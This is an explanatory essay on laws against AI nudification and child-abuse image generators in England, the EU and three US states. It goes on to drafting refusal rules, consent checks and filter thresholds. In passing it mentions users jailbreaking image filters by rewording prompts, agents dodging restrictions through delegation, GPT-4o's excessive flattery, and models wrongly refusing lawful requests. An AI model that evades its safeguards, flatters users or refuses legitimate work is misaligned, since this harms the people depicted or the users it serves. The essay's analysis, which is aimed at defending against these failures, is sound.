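To convict a developer as an accomplice, prosecutors must link the developer to a crime that a user committed or might commit. Generator offences need no such link. They make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for producing unlawful images, and a court can convict even if nobody has yet produced an unlawful image. The EU, Texas and Minnesota pursue a similar aim mainly through financial penalties.

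Almost any capable image model can produce a nude, so capability alone cannot distinguish an undressing app from a photo editor. Legislators have looked instead at the developer's intent, the tool's purpose, what it does in practice, and how well the developer safeguarded it.

Two invented products show how much the choice matters. The first is a general image editor that restyles photographs from written instructions. Its provider hosts it, and its only safeguard is a list of blocked words. Users regularly make nude pictures of real people with it, and some of the people depicted have complained to the company. The second is an undressing app, whose only function is to turn an uploaded photograph of a person into a nude image of them.

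### Tools made for child abuse images

In England and Wales, section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 criminalises tools for making child abuse images. Its text, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes programs, electronic files and services, so a LoRA, a full model and a hosted app can all qualify. The images include prohibited drawings as well as pseudo-photographs. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a sentence of at least 12 months also puts the offender on the sex offenders register.

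Section 46A was not in force on 28 July 2026, and there was no sign of a start date by early December. Until it starts, merely owning such a tool is not a crime under this section.

English law already treated data that software can convert into a picture as if it were the picture. Mai and colleagues consider whether that idea could extend to a model's weights, but they see a difficulty because a compressed file corresponds to one image, whereas weights encode a learned function. The government says in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that these specialised models were legal before the Act, even when offenders had trained them on abuse imagery or on one child's likeness. It cites an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

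English law already uses the phrase "made or adapted for use" in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon partly as an article made or adapted for use for causing injury. Courts have treated a flick knife as meeting that description, but not an ordinary kitchen knife, although both can kill. The 1953 Act also covers ordinary articles that their carrier intends to use as weapons, but section 46A has no equivalent provision. If courts read the new offence in the same way, a general image model would not become a CSA image-generator because it can produce abuse images, or because its owner plans to produce them.

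The government expects the same result. Its factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and section 46A contains no exemption for developers, so the developer of a general model has to rely on the words "made or adapted for use".

Those words less certainly protect a model with a mixed history. Suppose someone trains a LoRA on adult pornography and on innocent pictures of young teenagers, then publishes it as an art style. The file contains no statement of purpose, so a court would have to infer one from the training data, the name, the sample pictures and the site where the maker posted it. Mai and colleagues regard determining whether a model is specialised for abuse as an open technical question.

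If a tool falls within section 46A, good filters are no defence. Someone who possessed, supplied or offered it has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence applies to someone charged with making or adapting the tool. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom, and work to prevent or investigate crime.

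The possession offence can apply to people who mean well. A safety engineer who downloads a suspect LoRA to see what it does will possess a CSA image-generator if the suspicion is right, and cannot use the defence of ignorance because they already suspected it. The engineer would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or on the planned exemption for approved testers. A company should decide before the offence starts who, if anyone, may handle such files.

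Websites that let users share models have conditional protection. A host does not commit the offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know that the file was a CSA image-generator and, on finding out, promptly removed it or blocked access to it. A host that ignores a well-founded report loses this protection. The protection applies only to information that a user provided, so it never covers the company's own model.

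### Tools that make fake intimate images of adults

Section 66I, the equivalent offence for images of adults, has been in force since 29 June 2026. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant did this.

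Someone who sells an undressing app as a "fashion simulator" can therefore be guilty even if he believes the description. The circumstances presumably include how the company advertises the product, what it trained the model on and what most customers do with it.

Mai and colleagues call the English approach to tools "intent-based", but that label does not fit the text of either offence well. Section 66I relies on a reasonable person's judgment instead of the defendant's intention. In section 46A, the words "for use" suggest that the maker's purpose matters, but a person who only possesses the tool need not intend to make an image. Unlike section 46A, section 66I does not cover possession, so someone who downloads an undressing program and never runs it commits no offence under section 66I.

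A generator is any tool for creating purported intimate images of a person, whether or not that person consents. An app that adults use to make nude portraits of themselves is therefore probably a generator. Consent matters only to the defence. Unless one of the narrow exemptions for police, intelligence or Ofcom work applies, the app's provider must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent.

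The Act does not list those steps. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) offers the police non-statutory guidance on the offence, but courts are free to disagree with it. Because the defence requires all reasonable steps, a provider that blocks explicit prompts but never checks the finished pictures will struggle to explain the omission if competitors of its size do both. Cost and technical difficulty should still count, since each step has to be reasonable, and the defence does not require that the steps always worked.

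Because the provider carries the burden of proof, it needs records made at the time that show which safeguards it considered, how it tested them, why it rejected any of them, and what it did about complaints. A hosted provider supplies its service every day, so a court would probably expect the steps to keep up with the technology. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues make a similar argument about Germany, where they say a host must meet the current standard at each new request.

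Under both English offences, a director or manager who consents to or connives at a company's crime is also personally guilty. Conversely, section 250 makes the company guilty of its senior manager's crime.

### The EU's test of foreseeable output

The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the ban by adding two points to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and whether or not it depicts a real child.

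A company breaches the ban when it places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, but not when it only builds the capability or keeps an unreleased model that has it. Section 46A applies earlier in a product's life, because it punishes making and possession.

Paragraph (1a) sets two alternative tests for providers. A system fails if generating the prohibited material is its intended purpose. It also fails if three conditions all hold: the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features; producing it takes no significant technical modification; and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An outcome is reproducible if a type of request repeatedly yields fake nudes, but not if it was a single freak output.

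Recital 12 lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people may use the system, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider does not have to adopt all of these, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. "Demonstrably" means that the provider has to measure whether its refusals work. Refusal training that fails as soon as a user rewords the request would be hard to defend.

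Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital is slightly looser and accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get round the blocks. If "reliably" meant "always", the ban would cover nearly every general image generator, so the recital's reading is more plausible.

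Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A company with excellent refusals on launch day can still fall within the ban if it learns of a working bypass and does not fix it. Under Recital 12, providers should plan for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which includes rewording a prompt but generally not retraining the model. If the developer has already published the model's weights, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how it released them.

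### Which pictures the EU ban covers

The EU ban covers fewer pictures of adults than section 66E does. Recital 12 excludes realistic partial nudity in which the intimate parts stay hidden. A provider that copied its refusal rule from the AI Act would let a user generate a picture of a colleague in underwear, which can be a crime in England if she has not consented.

Under the recital, realism depends on whether the picture shows the person's face, body or voice credibly, however improbable the scene. This leaves little room for SpaceXSI's argument in the Asato case that viewers would recognise the images as implausible. The adult ban does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies.

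Paragraph (1b) excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as a new background or better contrast. An editor could therefore sharpen an existing fake nude without breaching point (ba), even though a Dutch user may already be committing a crime by possessing it. The exclusion does not apply to child abuse material.

An app made for intimate images is lawful in the EU if the adults it depicts explicitly consent. Its provider's safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox where the user vouches that someone else has consented would hardly be enough.

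### Users, fines and supervision

A business that uses an AI system for the purpose of making the prohibited material breaches the ban, however good the system's safeguards are. Using the system for any other purpose is not a breach. For example, an advertising agency that retouches product photographs with a poorly safeguarded editor does not breach the ban if the editor accidentally produces a nude.

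The ban does not cover private users. Paragraph (1a) prohibits use only by a deployer, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses an app at home to turn a neighbour's photograph into a nude image does not breach the AI Act, although he may still face punishment under national law. The company that supplied the app still faces a fine.

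That fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure is the maximum, so a nudification start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. A profitable app might treat that as a business cost. Supervisors can also have a system withdrawn from the market, which is probably the greater threat to a company with only one product.

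Köver describes enforcement as national, with the Bundesnetzagentur responsible in Germany and the Commission's AI Office coordinating across the EU, but Recitals 31 and 32 give the Commission a larger role. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The Commission also supervises systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok, which runs on its developer's own model and is part of X, would probably come under the Commission on both grounds. A small undressing app built on another developer's model would normally fall to a national authority.

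Providers have little official guidance on what counts as adequate. Jarovsky lists Commission guidelines, a code of practice and an FAQ for the duty to mark AI-generated content, but only the recitals for the nudification ban. The Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the ban existed.

### Objections to the EU ban

In June 2026, before Parliament's final vote, a coalition of nine organisations criticised the ban as too broad and too hurried. They included EDRi (a network of European digital rights groups), Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. Their joint position, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), is named after the package of amendments that contained the ban. The organisations accept that the harms are severe, but fear that loose concepts of intimacy and sexual content will affect sex workers, sexual health information, research and security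 testing, and that companies will filter too much. They also argue that a company should not be liable simply because someone can trick its general-purpose system into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking).

In recitals 12 to 14, the European Union's legislators argue that the limits on free expression and business are proportionate because the adult ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and excludes material made with consent. They add that providers of general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, not perfect ones.

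This largely meets the objection about jailbreaks, because a provider that maintains adequate safeguards is not liable for an isolated bypass. It answers the objection about over-filtering less convincingly. Recital 12 expressly protects medical uses and clothing try-on tools. But a provider risks a fine for letting a fake nude through and faces none under Article 5 for refusing a mammogram simulation, so a cautious company will be inclined to refuse both.

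The critics have a better case on procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for a regular review of the prohibited practices, after which the Commission could propose additions. Legislators instead put the ban into a package presented as simplification, and the coalition says they did not adequately consult the public, particularly the communities affected. Negotiators agreed the text on 7 May 2026, and companies had until 2 December to comply. Recitals 10 and 11 cite the rapid spread of these systems and say that the ban clarifies providers' obligations. The spread of the apps is a good reason to act quickly, but the ban has not yet given providers much clarity because it depends on the word "adequate".

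### Three tests in American states

American states have written their own rules for tools, and Mai and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Texas looks at the developer's intent, Tennessee at the tool's design and Minnesota at its function.

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or NCII. It is the easiest of these laws to satisfy, because a developer who also has a genuine lawful aim lacks that sole intent. Weak safeguards are at most evidence of the developer's intent.

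Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools and services designed for creating CSAM. England's section 46A also covers possession, but it requires the person found with the tool to prove ignorance, whereas in Tennessee the prosecution has to prove knowledge. The Tennessee law does not cover tools for making images of adults.

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program. According to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department (2026), these people may neither let users nudify images with it nor nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service. Under the law, an image is nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the identifiable person shown. Operators face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation,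 according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

The owner's intention and the product's main purpose don't matter under this test. The House summary lists only one exemption, for services that require technical skill from the user, which the legislature defined as substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. Traditional photo-editing software should qualify, because a convincing fake takes practice and care, but a service that needs only a photograph and a short instruction should not. Complicated software for running open models at home is harder to classify, and the exemption may protect some of the tools that determined offenders prefer.

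Read literally, the Minnesota law also covers harmless requests. An adult who asks a hosted editor for a nude version of their own selfie commits neither of the English adult offences. In Minnesota the provider would apparently break the law by making the image, because the summary lists no exception for consent. The law uses the definition of intimate parts from the state's law on sexual offences, which includes the inner thigh, so even the request to try on swimwear could be covered. It is also unclear whether a provider "allows" nudification when a user defeats a strong filter. A court might well decide that it does not, but the summary lists no defence of reasonable care.

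### The challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's ban on AI nudification passed the state House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0 (Minnesota House of Representatives, *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). In late July 2026, days before the law took effect on 1 August, xAI sued to block it under the First Amendment. The company argued that the law "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech" (MLex, *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'*, 2026).

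Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to suspend the law. On 31 July he wrote that xAI's delay in suing suggested the harm was not immediate, as FOX 9's *MN nudification ban will take effect Aug. 1* (2026) reported. On 4 September he found that the company had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and he left open the possibility of a permanent injunction, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

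xAI challenged the law as a whole before anyone had enforced it. The state's main argument on the constitutional question is that xAI must therefore show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) made this argument in its August brief, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Showing this will be hard, because many applications involve fake nudes of people who never agreed to them. A narrower challenge, limited to adults who edit their own pictures, would avoid much of this difficulty and would be harder for the state to answer.

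### The editor and the app under each law

The table applies the laws to the two invented products. It assumes that the undressing app takes no steps to check consent or age.

| Law | What the test depends on | Role of safeguards | General editor with weak filters | Undressing app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 46A (not in force in July 2026) | What someone made or adapted the tool for | No general defence | Probably outside | Uncertain; depends on whether it is for pictures of children |
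| Section 66I | What a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for | Defence if the provider took all reasonable steps | Uncertain; depends on marketing and actual use | Offence |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Intended purpose, or foreseeable and reproducible output | Adequate safeguards keep a general system outside the ban | In breach | In breach |
| Texas | Developer's sole intent | Evidence of intent | Outside | In breach if the developer had no lawful aim |
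| Tennessee | Design for CSAM, with knowledge | Evidence of design | Outside | Outside unless designed for CSAM |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | What the service lets users do | Can prevent a violation, but not a listed defence | In breach | In breach |

The editor's provider has its clearest problem in the EU. The company knows from complaints that users repeatedly obtain fake nudes without any technical modification. A list of blocked words is well below the state of the art, and the company has not corrected the reported misuse. It does not matter that most customers only want to restyle holiday photographs. In Minnesota, the provider is in breach simply because its service lets users nudify pictures of identifiable people.

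Section 66I is harder to apply to the editor. Most people would consider a general editor to be for editing pictures, even if users sometimes misuse it. That could change if the company advertised an "uncensored" mode, or if its own figures showed that customers used one feature mainly to undress people. The provider would then need the defence, and a list of blocked words would not amount to all reasonable steps.

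Better refusals and a working output filter could take the editor outside the EU ban, reduce the number of violations in Minnesota and supply evidence for a defence in England. They would make little difference in Texas or Tennessee, where the law already doesn't cover the editor because of what its developer intended and designed.

Section 46A may not cover the undressing app, even though the app will probably produce an illegal pseudo-photograph if a user uploads a child's photograph. The developer would argue that the app is for pictures of adults, and that being able to undress a child does not make it a tool for child abuse images. Prosecutors could cite advertisements aimed at school pupils, or sample pictures of young-looking people, as evidence that the developer also made it for images of children. The lack of an age check is weaker evidence, because section 46A concerns the tool's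 purpose rather than its safeguards.

Refusals alone cannot make the app a lawful business, because if its model refused every request to undress someone, the app would have nothing to sell. To operate legally in England or the EU, the developer would have to turn it into a service for consenting adults and reliably check who is in each photograph and whether they agreed. Even that service would apparently be illegal in Minnesota.

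## Writing the refusal rule

A refusal rule can't just restate the legal definition of the offence, because an image generator has less time and evidence than a court. The generator has to decide in seconds, from the prompt, any uploaded picture and the service's information about the account. A court decides months after the image was made, with witnesses and the defendant's phone in evidence. The instruction "do not create intimate images without consent" depends on consent, which the model has no way to check.

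OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for detailed rules partly because a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's situation or intentions, so specific rules make its behaviour more predictable than a general goal such as "be helpful and safe" would.

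### Three kinds of rule

An absolute refusal applies whatever the user says. It suits content that no justification could make acceptable, such as a photorealistic sexual image of a child. The few people with a legal defence for making such images, such as police investigators, don't need a public chatbot to do it.

A conditional refusal applies unless someone establishes a particular fact. Sexual images of real adults call for this kind of refusal, because the consent of the person shown can make the same image lawful. The rule has to specify the fact and who may establish it.

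The rule also needs to explicitly permit everything it doesn't prohibit. Otherwise, a model trained on many examples of refusal may treat a question about breast cancer as a request for pornography.

To draft these rules, a designer can go through the elements of the offence one at a time. An element that the system can observe goes into the rule almost unchanged. If the system can't observe it, the designer either drops it, which makes the rule wider than the statute, or replaces it with something the service can check. For section 66E, the English offence of creating an intimate image of an adult, the photographic look and the intimate state stay. "Another person" becomes "a real person", because the model can't tell whether a selfie shows the user. A check by the service replaces consent, and the user's reasonable belief and reasonable excuse drop out. A first draft might read:

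- **Absolute refusal:** Never create or edit an image so that it sexualises anyone who looks under 18, or whom the user describes as under 18. This includes drawings and invented children, and no stated purpose changes it.
- **Conditional refusal:** Do not create or edit a realistic image to show a real person's intimate parts, or to show them in underwear or in sexual activity, unless the service has confirmed that this person is an adult and agreed to this image. Statements in the conversation are not confirmation.
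- **Permission:** Otherwise help, including with medical and educational material, art and ordinary clothing.

The draft describes the finished picture and doesn't mention the editing technique. As Mai and colleagues point out, the operations behind nudification are harmless on their own and common in legitimate software. A ban on replacing clothes in photos would stop a tailor from showing a customer in a new jacket.

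Examples help a model apply such rules, and OpenAI prefers ones close to a difficult boundary, but these are hard to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. For the draft above, a request to undress a colleague would be a weak example. Better ones would be a request to make a swimsuit slightly transparent, or a request for a character whose stated age is 19 but who is otherwise described as a child.

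### What the extra width costs

The conditional refusal turns away some people who are doing nothing wrong. A couple who both want a nude portrait commit no offence under section 66E, but a service without a consent check will refuse them. They lose a picture they can probably get another way. Creating a fake nude of someone who never agreed would be an offence, and deleting the file would not undo it. This difference in harm strengthens the case for a wide rule.

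That argument justifies a broader rule only for elements of the crime that the system can't observe. A rule against showing real people in any swimwear would broaden the "intimate state" element, which a model can often judge from the request and the picture. It would block many ordinary holiday photographs without solving the problem of consent.

Wrongful refusals also affect some groups more than others. A rule that wrongly refuses 1% of all lawful requests may refuse a much larger share of those from nurses, life-drawing teachers or adults who look young. Designers can track this by listing, next to each element they drop, the lawful requests they expect the model to refuse as a result. Testers can later compare that list with what the model actually refuses.

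### What published policies forbid

Sexual content involving minors is the only category of content that OpenAI's Model Spec, in its October 2025 text, prohibits in all circumstances (OpenAI, 2025). The ban covers fiction, so if a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, the model should refuse, though it may offer a version without sexual detail. OpenAI places the ban at "root" level, where neither developers who build on the model nor users can override it. The ban doesn't depend on any country's law, and it goes further than the English image offences, which would not cover a written story. OpenAI has a practical reason to include text, as it reports that some users ask for content apparently intended to fulfil sexual fantasies about minors.

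Under the 2025 text, the model should not generate erotica about invented adults except in contexts such as science, history, news or art. This rule has the lower "system" authority, but according to OpenAI's March 2026 explanation, developers and users cannot override rules at either level, so only OpenAI can relax it. The company was already exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings, so it seems more concerned about the setting than about legality or harm to anyone depicted.

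In the same passage, OpenAI promises a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes of real people because they are potentially harmful. It doesn't say there whether the consent of the person shown would make a difference. A provider writing a conditional refusal has to decide whether it does.

OpenAI also lets the model transform some restricted or sensitive material that the user supplies, such as by translating or reformatting it, and tells the model to assume that the user has the necessary rights. That assumption is reasonable for a document but risky for a nude photograph of somebody else. The exception wouldn't permit digitally undressing anyone, because the model may not add new disallowed content, and it never applies to sexual content involving minors. It is less clear how the exception applies when a user uploads an existing fake nude and asks for a sharper copy. An image policy should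 address that request directly, and the conditional refusal drafted above would cover it more clearly if it also prohibited enhancing such images.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. One is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. However, he noticed that the explanation of root-level rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on breaking applicable laws or exposing private information, which he thinks was a mistake. The new emphasis has some merit for intimate images, since a fake nude may injure nobody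 physically. But a rule that depends on applicable law gives less protection where making the image privately is legal.

Another addition bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This matters for AI agents because they can operate other software. An agent that is barred from making a fake nude should also not send the photograph to an undressing website.

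Anthropic relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Still, the version published in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on generating CSAM. A model that relies on judgement may handle an unusual medical request better than one that follows a list. But a persistent user can argue with a model's judgement, which is a good reason to make the refusal absolute for CSAM.

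Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* gives developers sample rules to put in the instructions that accompany every conversation. One tells the model not to generate content that is malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive towards another person. A fake nude of a colleague might count as abusive, but a user could argue that it was only a private fantasy, so a developer of an image app should add a more specific rule. Developers can also delete these instructions, which makes them a poor place to keep an absolute refusal unless the model has also learned it.

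xAI has changed its approach under pressure, according to invideo, a company that sells AI video software. By its account Grok gained an optional adult mode in August 2025, and xAI restricted image generation in January 2026 after a backlash over deepfakes. Explicit images of minors remained blocked in every mode. This is a vendor's description of another company's product, so it is weak evidence of xAI's exact terms.

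None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind updates to the document and never covers every situation. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, also describes significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, contrary to OpenAI's specification. A regulator or court assessing a provider's safeguards will need test results as well as the policy.

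### Lawful work near the boundary

OpenAI's Model Spec counts some refusals as errors. If a user asks what happens in the body during sexual intercourse, the model should explain the biology, and the spec lists "I can't help with generating erotic content" as a wrong answer. The ban on sexual content involving minors also allows non-graphic sex education and allows people to describe abuse they suffered.

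The word "non-graphic" could still exclude some survivors. Suppose a woman pastes in the explicit statement she has written for the police and asks for a translation. The ban also covers transforming a user's own text, so the model would apparently have to refuse. The risk of sexual misuse is low, and she may have nobody else she wants to show it to. A provider could partly help survivors like her by letting the model discuss or summarise such a statement without reproducing the explicit passages. An image model needs no similar exception, because a survivor rarely needs a new picture of the abuse.

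A refusal rule that depends on consent needs a separate route for professionals such as doctors. The European Union exempts medical uses from its nudification ban if the patient has explicitly consented. It also exempts uses involving patients who can't consent, for instance in an emergency, if medical professionals use the system for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot can't verify that a user is a surgeon, but a hospital controls who logs in, so the provider could let verified hospitals handle consent under their own medical procedures.

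Fiction and art suffer when a model refuses a subject regardless of how the user wants to treat it. Invideo reports that GPT and Gemini refused to generate images of deceased characters and of teenagers in distress for film production, while Grok generated them. If those scenes were not sexual, the rules drafted above would allow them. On OpenAI's user forum, a complaint titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* describes a model responding that it would never allow explicit content, although the company's chief executive had announced erotica for adults. These anecdotes show that some users get refusals they consider wrong, but not how often.

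A provider can measure the problem with pairs of similar requests, one lawful and one not. A pair might contrast a pupil's question about puberty with a request to sexualise the pupil, or a museum's request to restore a painting of a naked infant with a request to make the infant's pose sexual. The provider needs only the text of the requests to test whether the model refuses only the unlawful one in each pair. Testing what an image model would draw raises separate legal problems.

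### Showing that someone consented

Anyone can type "she agreed", and users without consent have a strong reason to. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 requests to undress somebody in a photograph, the person shown has agreed. All five users with consent say so, and once the others learn that the claim works, 90% of them make it too. The service then receives about 91 claims of consent, of which five are true. A claim of consent therefore raises the chance that the person agreed only from 5% to about 5.5%.

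OpenAI applies similar reasoning to political persuasion. Its model should not write persuasion tailored to an individual, even when a user asks to have his own mind changed, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A user who uploads a face and writes "this is me" could be pretending in the same way. Under the Model Spec, the model should also never ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible for intimate images, since asking mostly teaches users which answer to give.

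Better evidence comes from the person in the picture. A service could contact them through their own account, have them take a live photograph, match it to the upload and check their age. It could then describe the proposed image and ask them to approve it. The European Union's recital on the ban refers to consent that is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, so one approval should not cover every later picture. For a selfie, the live photograph and age check may be enough, because the user is the person shown.

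In England, the relevant consent under section 66F is consent to the request itself, so a user who submits a prompt before asking the other person to approve it may already have committed an offence. The service should get that person's agreement to the request before it accepts the prompt.

Even a good check leaves errors when few requests are genuine. With the same 100 requests, suppose the check passes 95% of people who consented and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. On average, it approves 4.75 genuine requests and 0.95 others, so about one approved image in six would still lack consent. Users who know they will fail may stop trying, which would improve that figure. But an abusive partner can stand beside someone while she approves the picture, and the live photograph will not reveal that.

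The check also creates a database of faces linked to requests for nude images, which would be valuable to a blackmailer. The recital requires providers to collect consent in line with EU data protection law, so they should keep only the data they need to prove that the person agreed. Many general-purpose services will reasonably decide that the feature is not worth the risk and refuse such images altogether.

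### Deciding the five test requests

The table applies the drafted rules to the five requests introduced earlier, before any adjustment for a particular country.

| Test request | Kind of rule | Decision | Lawful requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undress a named colleague | Conditional refusal | Refuse unless the service has confirmed her age and consent | Colleagues who agreed, on services without a check |
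| Photorealistic nude of an invented adult | Permission | Allow on an adult service; check the result for apparent age | None under the rule itself, but some from errors about age |
| Sexual drawing of an invented child | Absolute refusal | Refuse | Drawings that some countries permit |
| Swimwear on the user's own photograph | Permission | Allow ordinary, opaque swimwear in a neutral pose | Few |
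| Nude version of a selfie, with stated consent | Conditional refusal | Refuse unless a live match and an age check succeed | Adults on services without a check |

The colleague's case is easy in practice, because a general image editor will almost never have her confirmed consent.

A provider may refuse the invented adult too, as OpenAI's 2025 text would require in most contexts. The provider should record this as a product decision so that nobody later mistakes it for a legal requirement. A provider that allows the request should withdraw permission if the user names a real person, uploads a photograph or loads a LoRA trained on somebody's face, since the figure is then no longer invented.

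Several of the laws discussed above don't ban every sexual drawing of a child, but a model should refuse them all because it can't predict which ones a court would find obscene. Few lawful projects depend on such images, so refusing them all does little harm.

A model asked to show someone in swimwear doesn't need to confirm whose photograph it is, since the edit would normally be lawful even if the picture were of a friend. A shop can reduce the risk further by offering only its own garments and fixed poses. If the person looks under 18, a general-purpose image editor should decline to replace everyday clothes with swimwear. This rule covers more than English law prohibits, but a child can see the swimwear on a mannequin instead.

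The nude selfie is the least comfortable of the five requests to refuse, because adults may do as they like with their own pictures. But a service without verification can't distinguish that adult from a 16-year-old, or from someone holding a former partner's selfie.

### How strict to make the filter

Models and the filters placed around them apply these rules imperfectly. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are unlawful. One filter catches 95% of the unlawful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. A stricter filter catches 99% but wrongly blocks 5%. The last column of the table shows the results of using both filters, as explained below. All the figures are invented.

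| Daily result | Moderate filter | Strict filter | Strict for risky requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests stopped | 9,500 | 9,900 | 9,860 |
| Unlawful requests missed | 500 | 100 | 140 |
| Lawful requests blocked | 99,900 | 499,500 | 107,540 |
| Share of blocked requests that were unlawful | 8.7% | 1.9% | 8.4% |

Moving from the moderate filter to the strict one stops 400 more unlawful requests and blocks 399,600 more lawful ones, which is 999 wrongful refusals for each additional unlawful request stopped. The stricter filter is justified if one unlawful image does more harm than 999 wrongful refusals, which is plausible for a photorealistic image of child abuse. Users lose little if the extra refusals mostly affect holiday pictures, but the filter is harder to defend if they affect medical patients or people describing their abuse.

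A provider can avoid much of this choice by using different filters for different kinds of requests. Suppose 200,000 of the daily requests combine a photograph of a person with a change to their clothing or pose, and that this group contains 9,000 of the 10,000 unlawful requests. The provider uses the strict filter for this group and the moderate filter for all other traffic. It stops 360 more unlawful requests than it would with the moderate filter alone, but also refuses 7,640 more lawful ones, or about 21 for each additional unlawful request stopped. The real ratio would probably be higher, because lawful requests in this group look more like unlawful ones and the filter would confuse them more often.

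Strictness is also more valuable when creating the content is itself a crime, because each of the 500 requests that the moderate filter misses may already have resulted in a crime by the time an output check examines the picture.

These totals also understate what a persistent user can achieve. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the moderate filter, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the strict filter, the chance would be just under 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may keep blocking the same request or keep missing it. But a provider that looks only at single requests will overestimate its protection against people who keep trying. Stopping an account after several clear attempts may help more than making the filter stricter for everyone.

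Because unlawful requests are rare, most of the requests that either filter blocks are lawful. Precision measures the share of flagged items that are actually unlawful. It falls as unlawful material becomes rarer, so a filter that is precise on a test set with equal numbers of lawful and unlawful items can be wrong about most of the items it flags in live traffic. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its CSAM image classifier covers offline and online evaluation separately and includes a section on understanding precision online.

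### What the refusal should tell the user

With the moderate filter, about 91% of the people who see a refusal have asked for something lawful, so the message should not accuse the user of a crime. The provider should have stronger evidence than one automated block before it closes an account or reports someone to the police.

For the colleague's photograph, a suitable message would be: "I can't make nude or sexual images of real people. I can change the background or the style of this photo." This gives the general rule and offers an alternative without revealing which words or features triggered the filter. It also leaves out whether the user has broken the law, because the model doesn't have the facts to decide that, and a mistake could frighten an innocent person or reassure a guilty one.

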